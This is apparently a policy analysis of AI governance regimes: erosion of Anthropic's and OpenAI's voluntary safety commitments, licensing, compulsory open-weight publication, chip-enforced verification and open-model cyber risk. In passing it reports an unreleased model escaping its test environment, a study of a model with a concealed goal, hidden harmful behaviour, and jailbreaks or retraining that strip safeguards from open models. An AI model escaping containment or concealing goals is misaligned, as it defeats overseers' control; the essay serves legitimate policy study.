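The result depends on someone noticing breaches and on sanctions being severe enough to deter them. The Seoul and White House commitments include no sanctions. The model counts only the developers' own losses, so a 30% risk of disaster can look acceptable. That may be reasonable for a product whose failure ruins only its maker, but not for an AI system that could kill people who had no part in the race. The model therefore gives good support for adding sanctions to promises, but very little for leaving developers free to refuse them.

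### Anthropic's promise to pause

The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows what can happen to a strong promise as competition increases. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. It committed to pausing training or delaying releases whenever its models' capabilities grew faster than its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

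Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic also would not discount a model's danger just because other companies' models were already as dangerous, since doing so might start a "race to the bottom".

The early versions had exceptions, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Version 2, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

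The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* shows that this exception was in a footnote to a paragraph about policy changes. The main text still set strict rules. If a new model in training became as capable as one that required stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. If it couldn't adequately protect an existing model even with temporary measures, it would delete the weights. Anyone who read only the main text could easily have missed that a careless rival might release Anthropic from these duties.

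The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In its explanation of version 3, Anthropic (2026) said the earlier policy had led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated those filters in May 2025. It also noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop capable states from stealing weights became a recommendation, although Anthropic kept its existing protections. The company also began publishing Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that the company does not treat as hard commitments.

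Anthropic gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place.

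The main argument for the change was that if a careful company paused while its rivals carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause.

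On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue the wrong goals. Two weeks later, version 3 of its policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, based on doubling the speed of AI progress, and dropped the obligation.

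This doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. The rewrite had presumably been under way for some time, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. But an outsider who saw only the documents couldn't tell whether the change was an honest correction or was made for convenience.

### When a close rival has weak safeguards

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, and version 3.4, from July, was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). An appendix sets out what the company will do in three competitive situations. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerates AI progress.

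| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, has contained the risk | Match or exceed the competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
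| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose Anthropic and a rival with weak safeguards are both about to finish a highly capable model. Anthropic has no significant lead, so the commitment for a leader doesn't apply. The commitment to match careful competitors doesn't apply either, because the rival is careless. If some competitor has a better safeguard, Anthropic must try to match it but doesn't have to wait. The appendix therefore doesn't require a delay when competitive pressure is probably strongest.

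Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer, but it would be almost impossible to prove that a company had failed to do this. In April, after readers asked for clarification, it confirmed in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would still have to approve a decision that relied heavily on rivals' risks, but they could do so without any delay.

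The two commitments that can require a delay also don't cover models below the "highly capable" level, though Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. Both commitments depend on good evidence about competitors, and Anthropic admits that it will often have too little information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment.

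These terms make sense in an assurance game, where a developer benefits from being careful only if others are careful too. But if two developers adopt them and neither has strong evidence about the other, neither has to delay. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could be the first to provide that evidence, if the companies let them publish enough for a rival to judge.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

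In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky wrote that he expected the loss of "hard commitments" to upset people. He led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy but was giving his own views. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Critics reply that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was much firmer than that.

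Williams and Freund, writing on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) but not on GovAI's behalf, thought the critics had a point because Anthropic had given the impression that its promise to pause was binding and hadn't corrected it. Their first reaction to version 3 was negative, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

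They became more positive about Anthropic's change of policy after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and later used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate the extra risk from its own models. They preferred an honest change of policy to either. But they also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and should have been lobbying harder for regulation.

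Anthropic changed the policy through its own procedure, so it didn't break a rule in force. But it withdrew the promise before it became hard to keep, and it openly described restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". In 2026 it reasoned that the danger from other companies' models could affect what Anthropic could acceptably do, which was very close to the excuse it had rejected in 2023. Anyone who trusted the company because of the original promise has good reason to feel misled.

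Williams and Freund are right that an honest modest promise is better than an ambitious one that nobody intends to keep. But this is a strong argument against relying on voluntary promises for the most dangerous models. Anthropic comes close to accepting that argument. It thinks the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for outside bodies to decide whether each developer's safety arguments are good enough.

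### OpenAI's clause and the delays of 2026

OpenAI included a similar exception in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

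OpenAI can therefore lower its fixed standard, whereas Anthropic now starts from a lower standard that it may raise. OpenAI's version is better for outsiders because the company has to announce any reduction. But being more protective than a reckless rival may still leave weak safeguards. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet once the rival's model is available, since OpenAI can argue that its own model adds little to the danger. Google DeepMind kept even more freedom in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

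Since then, both OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily slowed down. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The following month, Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have downsides but thought it was worthwhile.

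A joint slowdown also has a legal problem, because an agreement between competitors to produce less can look like a cartel. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the US government to waive antitrust law so that companies can coordinate. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes Altman presenting three industry proposals for pacing to employees, and casts doubt on whether all the frontier developers will easily agree on one.

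On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling this "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. In October, Amodei had defended Anthropic's record by noting that it had held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*).

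Investors don't seem to have objected to the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement. This is weak evidence that caution does little financial harm, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption spread over the same weekend and may also have raised the price.

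Amodei wants companies to have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, but Anthropic is trying only 14 days by itself. The difference roughly indicates how much longer a willing company might wait if its competitors had to wait too. The delays show that developers sometimes slow down for safety. They also depend heavily on the people in charge, since Anthropic will decide in January whether to extend its delay, and other executives might never have started one.

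### The same race under a licence or compulsory publication

Closed corporate development leaves the two developers in the original prisoner's dilemma, as does a voluntary agreement if the expected penalty for breaking it is below 40. Licensing changes their incentives because the authority can refuse permission to a developer that cuts safeguards. Suppose an application costs each developer 20 and a refusal costs 100 in lost sales. Cutting safeguards still gains a developer 40, so keeping them is more profitable if the authority detects more than 40% of cases. If it detects 80%, the expected penalty is 80, and both developers keep their safeguards.

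Suppose there is no licence, but the law makes both developers publish their weights. Each earns less, say 40 if both are careful and 35 if both cut corners, because other companies can sell access to its model. Getting ahead is also worth less, because the rival can download the leader's model. Cutting corners might then gain 10 instead of 40. Both developers still cut corners, since the law doesn't punish them for it.

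Developers also have to decide whether to build a model at all. If that costs 50, the results are:

| Rule | Gain from cutting safeguards | Average penalty | What both developers do | Profit for each after building costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effective penalty | 40 | 0 | Cut | 10 |
| Licence | 40 | 80 | Keep | 30 |
| Compulsory publication | 10 | 0 | Cut | −15 |

In this example, a licence makes investment more attractive because it protects a careful developer from being undercut. But if the application cost more than 50, nobody would invest. Publication makes investment unprofitable, so each company would rather wait and download the other's model. Public money or income from related products could make up the loss. People who think AI is advancing too quickly may welcome the lower investment, but others will see it as the main objection to requiring publication.

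Compulsory publication brings the other teams closer to the leader and lets new ones join. Both changes usually reduce safety in the Armstrong model. Publication also makes winning less valuable, which should reduce the temptation to cut corners, but the model can't capture this because it assumes that one team takes the whole prize. The overall effect depends on how much of the prize is left once everyone has the weights.

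A licence doesn't remove competitive pressure from activities it doesn't cover. Developers could still cut corners on internal models, or rush to be first to apply for a licence. Governments may also face a prisoner's dilemma, each relaxing its licensing rules for fear that developers in another country will get ahead. Amodei gives a version of this fear, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, as one reason for rejecting a complete pause.

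### Signs that a promise is eroding

A company rarely announces that it is giving up on a promise because of competition. Some earlier signs are visible from outside:

| Sign | Example |
|---|---|
| A fixed standard becomes a comparison with rivals | In 2023 Anthropic refused to count the danger from other companies' models; its 2026 policy lets such comparisons justify going ahead |
| A threshold moves just as models approach it | Anthropic replaced its threshold for automated research two weeks after reporting that it was increasingly hard to rule out |
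| A duty becomes a goal, or advice to the whole industry | Anthropic moved protection against theft by capable states to its industry recommendations |
| A missed deadline leads to a longer one | In 2024 Anthropic finished some tests three days late and extended the interval from three months to six |
| Fewer people can see the evidence | Since July 2026 Anthropic has had to share completely unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, no longer with all regular-clearance staff |
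| People who check on safety lose their jobs | OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, for reasons that remain in dispute |

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. Anthropic said the extra time improved the late tests, and restricting access to sensitive information makes it harder to steal. There is more reason to worry if several changes all make the promise easier to keep, or if they come shortly before keeping it would have become expensive. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions, so anyone can check what those revisions removed. When a company publishes only the latest version, outsiders need to save the old ones themselves.

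## Assessing public-weight requirements

A public-weight requirement, unlike a licence or a voluntary promise, stops a developer from keeping its weights private. No major jurisdiction has adopted one, so an assessment has to rely on proposals and on the record of models whose weights companies released voluntarily.

### What a developer would have to publish

A law could take one of three forms:

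| Form | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights on release | The model that customers use | Its staff, data and hardware | Any danger the tests missed is public from the first day |
| All weights after a delay | A model that has been on sale for some time | Sole control while the model is new | The company is alone with its best model when that matters most |
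| A smaller related model | Something to study | The frontier model itself | The small model may lack the large one's most dangerous abilities |

Under any public-weight requirement, someone has to check that the company has published the right weights. A company could publish a weaker model than the one it sells, or leave out recent improvements. An auditor with access to both versions could send them the same few thousand requests and compare the answers.

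In the United States, companies could also object that their weights are trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation for disclosing a company's secrets, but not if the company handed them over knowing that the rules allowed disclosure. A law limited to future models would therefore be legally safer than one that covered existing ones.

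### Verified Open Weights

Andre Kramer (2026) proposes enforcing publication through the chips themselves. He regards both corporate promises and central licensing as dangerous single points of failure, and calls his alternative Verified Open Weights. It has three parts:

1. Before running a model, an advanced chip calculates a checksum of its weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number.
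2. The chip blocks the model unless its weights are public. If someone has trained the model further, the changes must be public too.
3. Further training needs the approval of several parties, for example three.

The third part is a form of licensing, since the three parties can stop a training run. Kramer wants to make secret large-scale training much harder, and publishing weights during training would do that. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Publishing a copy every day of a 90-day run would mean 180 terabytes, which a large company could manage. But its rivals could follow the training throughout, and the company would have no lead by the time it finished.

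Testing a model requires running it, so if chips block every unpublished model, a dangerous one becomes public before anyone can find out that it is dangerous. An exemption for tests would solve this, but a company could then label its secret work as testing. A public-weight requirement would also force a hospital that adapts a published model to its own patient records to publish the adapted weights, from which an outsider might be able to recover some of the records.

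Readers asked Kramer how he would enforce the scheme on all hardware and handle the danger of public weights. One reader pointed out that Anthropic had caught the 2025 espionage campaign by monitoring its users. Kramer conceded that the scheme is a huge undertaking, but thinks the risk of an authoritarian takeover justifies it. He added that "publicly accessible" need not mean equally accessible to everyone. Unequal access would help with misuse, but someone would have to decide who gets access, and Kramer wants to avoid that sort of central power.

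### Could chips enforce publication?

A model's weights are hard to distinguish from the numbers in a weather simulation, since a chip processes both as large tables of numbers to multiply. A developer could make the weights harder to identify by encrypting them, dividing them among thousands of chips or rounding them slightly, which would change the checksum. The chips already in data centres don't contain the lock needed to enforce the requirement, and a country that makes its own chips could leave it out.

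Research on verifying how people use computing power gives some grounds for optimism. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify many international AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. But the paper addresses whether one state can tell if another is complying, while Kramer's scheme has to stop a forbidden computation on every advanced chip, including chips whose owners are trying to defeat the lock.

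The tools for this are at an early stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes the field as still emerging, and is itself a draft that invites engineers to point out its mistakes. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, recommend a dedicated, publicly backed research programme. If a legislature passed Kramer's scheme now, it would be relying on equipment that engineers still have to develop.

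The same lock could instead be used to restrict open-weight models. The forum post *What if we enforced AI model safety at the level of GPUs* proposes checks on chips to reduce the danger from open-weight models that lack safeguards. In either scheme, whoever decides which models the chips accept has enormous power. A government that took over Kramer's register of published models could use it to ban any model it disliked.

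Kramer suggests starting with a much more modest step, checking that the model someone is running is the published one. This would be useful to a company that rents an open model from a cloud provider, and it wouldn't require anyone to publish anything.

### Small "analog" models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, propose a milder requirement that needs no new hardware. When a laboratory releases a frontier model, it would also have to do the following:

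1. Train a small model of a similar design on the same data, and teach it to imitate the large one. It must have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters.
2. Check that the small model doesn't give away dangerous abilities.
3. Publish its weights within one to three months, with a general description of the data and enough documentation for others to reproduce the process.

Regulators could fine a laboratory that didn't comply or suspend its future releases. The first year would be voluntary.

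Under the proposal, outsiders would discover safety techniques on the small model and the laboratory would apply them to the large one. An experiment cited by Upadhyay and colleagues provides some evidence that this can work. Researchers found a way to suppress a hidden harmful behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters, then transferred it to models with 1.5 and 3 billion, where the behaviour fell from nearly 100% of cases to under 5%. But a frontier model may have a trillion parameters or more, over 300 times as many as the largest model in that experiment, and according to the proposal, some behaviour may appear only at full size.

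The estimated cost of a small model with 8 billion parameters is $92,759, including $70,053 for 5,700 hours of chip time to train it from scratch. That looks far too low if the small model must use the same data as the large one. Training 8 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 9.6 × 10²³ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for the type in the estimate, would need about 670,000 hours. At the same price of $12.29 an hour, the chip time would cost about $8 million, which a frontier developer could still easily afford.

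Requiring companies to publish a model's weights a set number of months after its release is the easiest public-weight requirement to enforce, because a regulator can see when a company releases a model and count the months. It would help researchers, but it would do very little about concentrated power, because the company would still have exclusive control of its newest models.

### Downloading, running, modifying and improving

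How much control open weights give a person depends on what that person can afford to do with them, though supporters often describe open weights as giving people ownership of AI.

The American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model, in July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026), it has 975 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion of them for an average prompt. This greatly reduces computation but not memory use, because the hardware must hold all 975 billion. Compressed to one byte each, they take up 975 gigabytes, which fits on two servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each, with room to spare. At Amazon's May 2025 on-demand price of $12.29 per chip per hour, the 16 chips cost about $197 an hour.

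| Ability | What it takes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Download Inkling | Up to 2 terabytes of storage | The price of a hard drive |
| Run it for a year | 16 chips | $1.7 million |
| Modify it | A short period of retraining | From a few thousand dollars |
| Train a successor of the same size | 3.4 million hours of chip time | $42 million |

The last line assumes 20 trillion tokens of data and the same chip speed as before. It covers a single successful run and excludes staff, failed experiments and the later stages of training. Long contracts and cheaper providers could reduce all these figures considerably, but even at a third of the price, running Inkling for a year would cost more than half a million dollars.

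These costs hinder people who want to run their own AI much more than they hinder criminals. A town library that wants a permanent AI system of its own has to find the money every year, while a criminal who needs the model for three hours pays about $590. Buying access to an open model from a cloud company costs far less because many customers share the hardware, but the company can refuse to serve them.

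Many businesses can afford to modify a model, and Voss, in *The Model You Cannot Fork*, describes the appeal to a European company of adapting one on its own hardware without any data leaving the building. However, the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, notes that people who download a model today can use it but can't improve on it, because that would take a frontier laboratory's computing power. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, compares this with open-source software, which volunteers can build by giving their time, whereas training a model also takes a great deal of hardware and energy.

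A public-weight requirement would take power from companies that develop models and give much of it to companies that own chips. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing power, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, signed the industry's July letter in defence of open weights. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) explains that Nvidia has good reason to build open models itself, since they give people something to run on its products. Competition between several cloud companies is still better than dependence on one developer. But to spread power widely, the requirement would also have to provide public access to computing power.

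### How far behind are open models?

Several groups have measured the gap between open and closed models on cyberattacks, and their estimates are close. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, performs about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reported that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and the model performed about as well as Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one.

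A few months can make a big difference to a model's ability. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American test in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party declared in a joint report that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month gap in cybersecurity. The foreword bases this on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with a closed model that appeared five months earlier, so the implied gap isn't far from the other estimates. It also relies on an analysis by an American developer. The details match *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu. A US government testing centre independently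 called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

The gap between closed and open models has given defenders time to prepare. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software by the time comparable open models arrived. A law requiring Anthropic to publish the weights on the first day would have given attackers the model at the same time as defenders. If the law had allowed a year's delay, it would have given attackers little they couldn't already download, at least for cyberattacks.

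### Evidence of harm and benefit

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and can also switch off any filters that sit outside it. The House committees estimated that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 would cost a few thousand dollars in computing power. Often users don't need to remove them. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the UK institute's cyber tasks.

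One possible remedy is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report promising results when developers remove material on a whole scientific field, but one attempt on an OpenAI open-weight model was ineffective. It is also unclear whether this could work for hacking, because the same skills help people defend computers.

Attackers are already using open models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The House committees cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions this autumn used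 a DeepSeek model.

The British evidence against open weights is weaker than it first appears. Some of the attackers may have used closed models, because resellers provide illicit access to models that companies keep on their own servers. The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But many organisations don't follow good practice, and attacks are getting cheaper. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro in the UK institute's tests cost about $42. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, which leaves even careful users exposed in the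 meantime.

For biology, the best direct evidence comes from a laboratory trial with 153 novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports that some participants were randomly given access to AI models, while the others could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed a core set of tasks, and the difference was not significant. This is mildly reassuring about novices using the models of that time. But only nine people completed the whole set, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial also did not test trained biologists or the models of late 2026, and the best open models are now well ahead of anything the participants used.

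The benefits to research are easier to demonstrate. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* points out that scientists learned how shallow models' refusals are, and how easily people can remove them, only because they could study open weights. In the 2025 experiment on a model with a concealed goal, only the teams with the weights found the goal. Businesses benefit too. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had used Chinese open models for tasks including customer assistance, coding and stocktaking.

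There is less evidence that open models help defenders as much as attackers. Thinking Machines cites the team that won a US government contest by retraining a model to find and repair software faults. But David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. The Hugging Face break-in isn't evidence against open weights, since a closed company's agents carried it out.

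### The dispute of 2026

American politicians began to take open weights much more seriously in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that it had 235 signatories by early August.

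The signatories concede that nobody can control weights after release. They oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find faults in a model they can examine. They also think that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask for public investment in computing power and data, but don't ask the government to make anyone publish weights. Many of them, including OpenAI and Google, keep their own best models closed.

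Amodei didn't sign the letter. In Anthropic's reply, he denied ever having wanted a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He pointed out that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals from using them. He wants compulsory pre-release tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputes the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where an attacker might move quickly but a defence could take years.

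Amodei is right that the letter assumes too much about defence. But he doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails the test. If the government forbids its release, that model is effectively banned. Alexander makes a similar point about Anthropic's support for models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", since the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

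Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, thinks Anthropic's campaign against distillation would protect its own business. He argues an American ban on open models would fail because a bad actor could easily get the same model from China. He thinks only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and governments aren't close to one. Amodei also says testing would have to be global, but he is more hopeful that China would cooperate against biological weapons. Lambert's argument also applies to an American requirement to publish weights, which would expose American models while leaving Chinese companies free to close theirs.

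Alexander is neutral on open weights and would rather wait. He expects them to prove unsustainable, but thinks that fighting them now would use up political goodwill that AI safety advocates need for other causes. AI should make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so he expects criminals to cause a limited disaster first. He expects politicians to ban open weights after that, because governments dislike preparing for disasters but overreact once a small one happens.

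This is a reasonable political forecast, but a ban can't remove models people have already downloaded. Alexander's plan works only if no model published by the time of the first small disaster can cause a large one. He acknowledges the related risk that AI might improve too fast for a small attack to come first. Waiting would be even more dangerous under a public-weight requirement, because companies would have to keep publishing models until the legislature changed the law.

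The House chairs worry mainly about where the models come from, and they favour open weights as long as Americans produce them. They compare Chinese open models with Huawei equipment, which American networks bought because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. Their report recommends keeping the Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and its first set of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative".

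Thinking Machines has the most practical proposal for publishing weights safely. A developer would first give selected defenders monitored access so they could repair their systems. Approved users could then retrain the model on the developer's servers, and approved researchers could examine its internal workings. Next, the public would get monitored access, and the developer might then publish the weights. At each stage the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, so it might never publish them.

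Thinking Machines tested Inkling by training versions that complied with harmful requests, and concluded that publication would add no material risk beyond that of existing open models. This is a sensible test, but it compares each new model only with those already available. A series of models could therefore each pass while their combined increase in risk became dangerous, particularly if one developer's careless release set the standard for the rest. Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't yet decided what evidence would justify moving a model to the next stage or halting its progress.

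None of these participants supports a duty to publish frontier weights, so it would be a mistake to cite any of them in favour of a public-weight requirement. The letter and Lambert defend the freedom to publish, and staged release depends on the developer being able to withhold weights.

### Irreversibility and the incentive to invest

Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI quickly reversed an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but had no reliable way to recall copies of gpt-oss-120b, one of its open-weight models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

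A delay before publication helps only if someone uses it to look for faults. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of containing a danger that would do 1,000 units of harm once the model is public, and publishing six months earlier brings 30 units of benefit. The expected harm is 50 units. If testing and monitored use during those six months would reveal the danger 80% of the time, waiting avoids 40 units of expected harm, which is more than the benefit lost. If they would reveal it only half the time, waiting avoids just 25 units and publishing earlier is better. Waiting is worthwhile only if they would reveal the danger more than 60% of the time.

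The calculation also assumes that someone can cancel publication after discovering the danger, but a strict requirement has no such exception. If the law lets the developer decide, any company that would rather keep its weights private can claim to have found a danger. If an authority decides, the requirement becomes a licensing system in which companies need permission to withhold weights.

Delay also protects the developer's income. Frontier models lose value quickly as better ones appear. If a model's revenue halved every four months, its developer would earn about 65% of the total in the first six months and 87.5% in the first year. Upadhyay and colleagues compare their proposal with the rules for generic drugs, under which other manufacturers may copy a medicine after the patent expires. A year's delay could similarly give an AI developer time to earn money from a model before others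 can use its weights, whereas publication on release would make the developer compete immediately with companies that had paid nothing for the training.

Somebody would still have to pay for models that don't recover their cost. Nvidia might do so to sell more chips, and other developers might earn money by helping customers adapt models. The House chairs say leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses with the help of state funds and subsidised computing power. If a public-weight requirement drove private investors away, governments and chip companies would have more say over which models exist. That may or may not be an improvement, but it isn't the decentralisation that most supporters of open weights want.

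A delay long enough to protect safety and investment also gives a company sole control of its newest model for longer. Its lead is greatest during that period, so delayed publication does little to prevent the seizure of power that Davidson et al. fear. Immediate publication would do more, but at a much greater risk of misuse. Of the two full-weight options, a delay of about a year seems more defensible, provided that an independent body can stop the publication of a dangerous model. Publication after such a delay would mainly spread benefits and help research.

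### Decision rights under a public-weight requirement

| Decision | Simple duty to publish on release | Kramer's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Start training | The company | The company, but continuing needs the approval of several parties |
| Inspect | Anyone with the hardware, though not the training data or unreleased models | Anyone with the hardware, including during training |
| Release | The company decides when to release, and must then publish | Publication has to come before any use |
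| Set conditions of use | Whoever runs a copy, within the law and any licence terms | The same, as long as the chip accepts the model |
| Modify | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | The same, but they must publish the changes |
| Withdraw | Nobody, once others have copies | Possibly whoever controls the register, by removing the model from it |
| Take the profit | Anyone who sells access, especially owners of computing power | The same |

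Under a simple duty to publish, each person who runs a copy decides whatever the law and the licence leave open. The legislature can repeal the duty, but repeal would affect only models that are still private. Under Kramer's scheme, the same decisions could fall to whoever controls the register and the software on the chips. A change to the register or the software could alter the rules for every connected chip at once, possibly without a legislative vote.

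## Comparing the four regimes on one case

An invented case makes it easier to see where the four regimes differ. Alder, a company in a country with laws and courts much like America's, finishes training a model on 1 January. In tests, the model breaks into well-defended networks without human help. Birch, a domestic rival, will have an equally capable model on 1 April. Cedar, a foreign developer that publishes the weights of all its models, will have one on 1 July.

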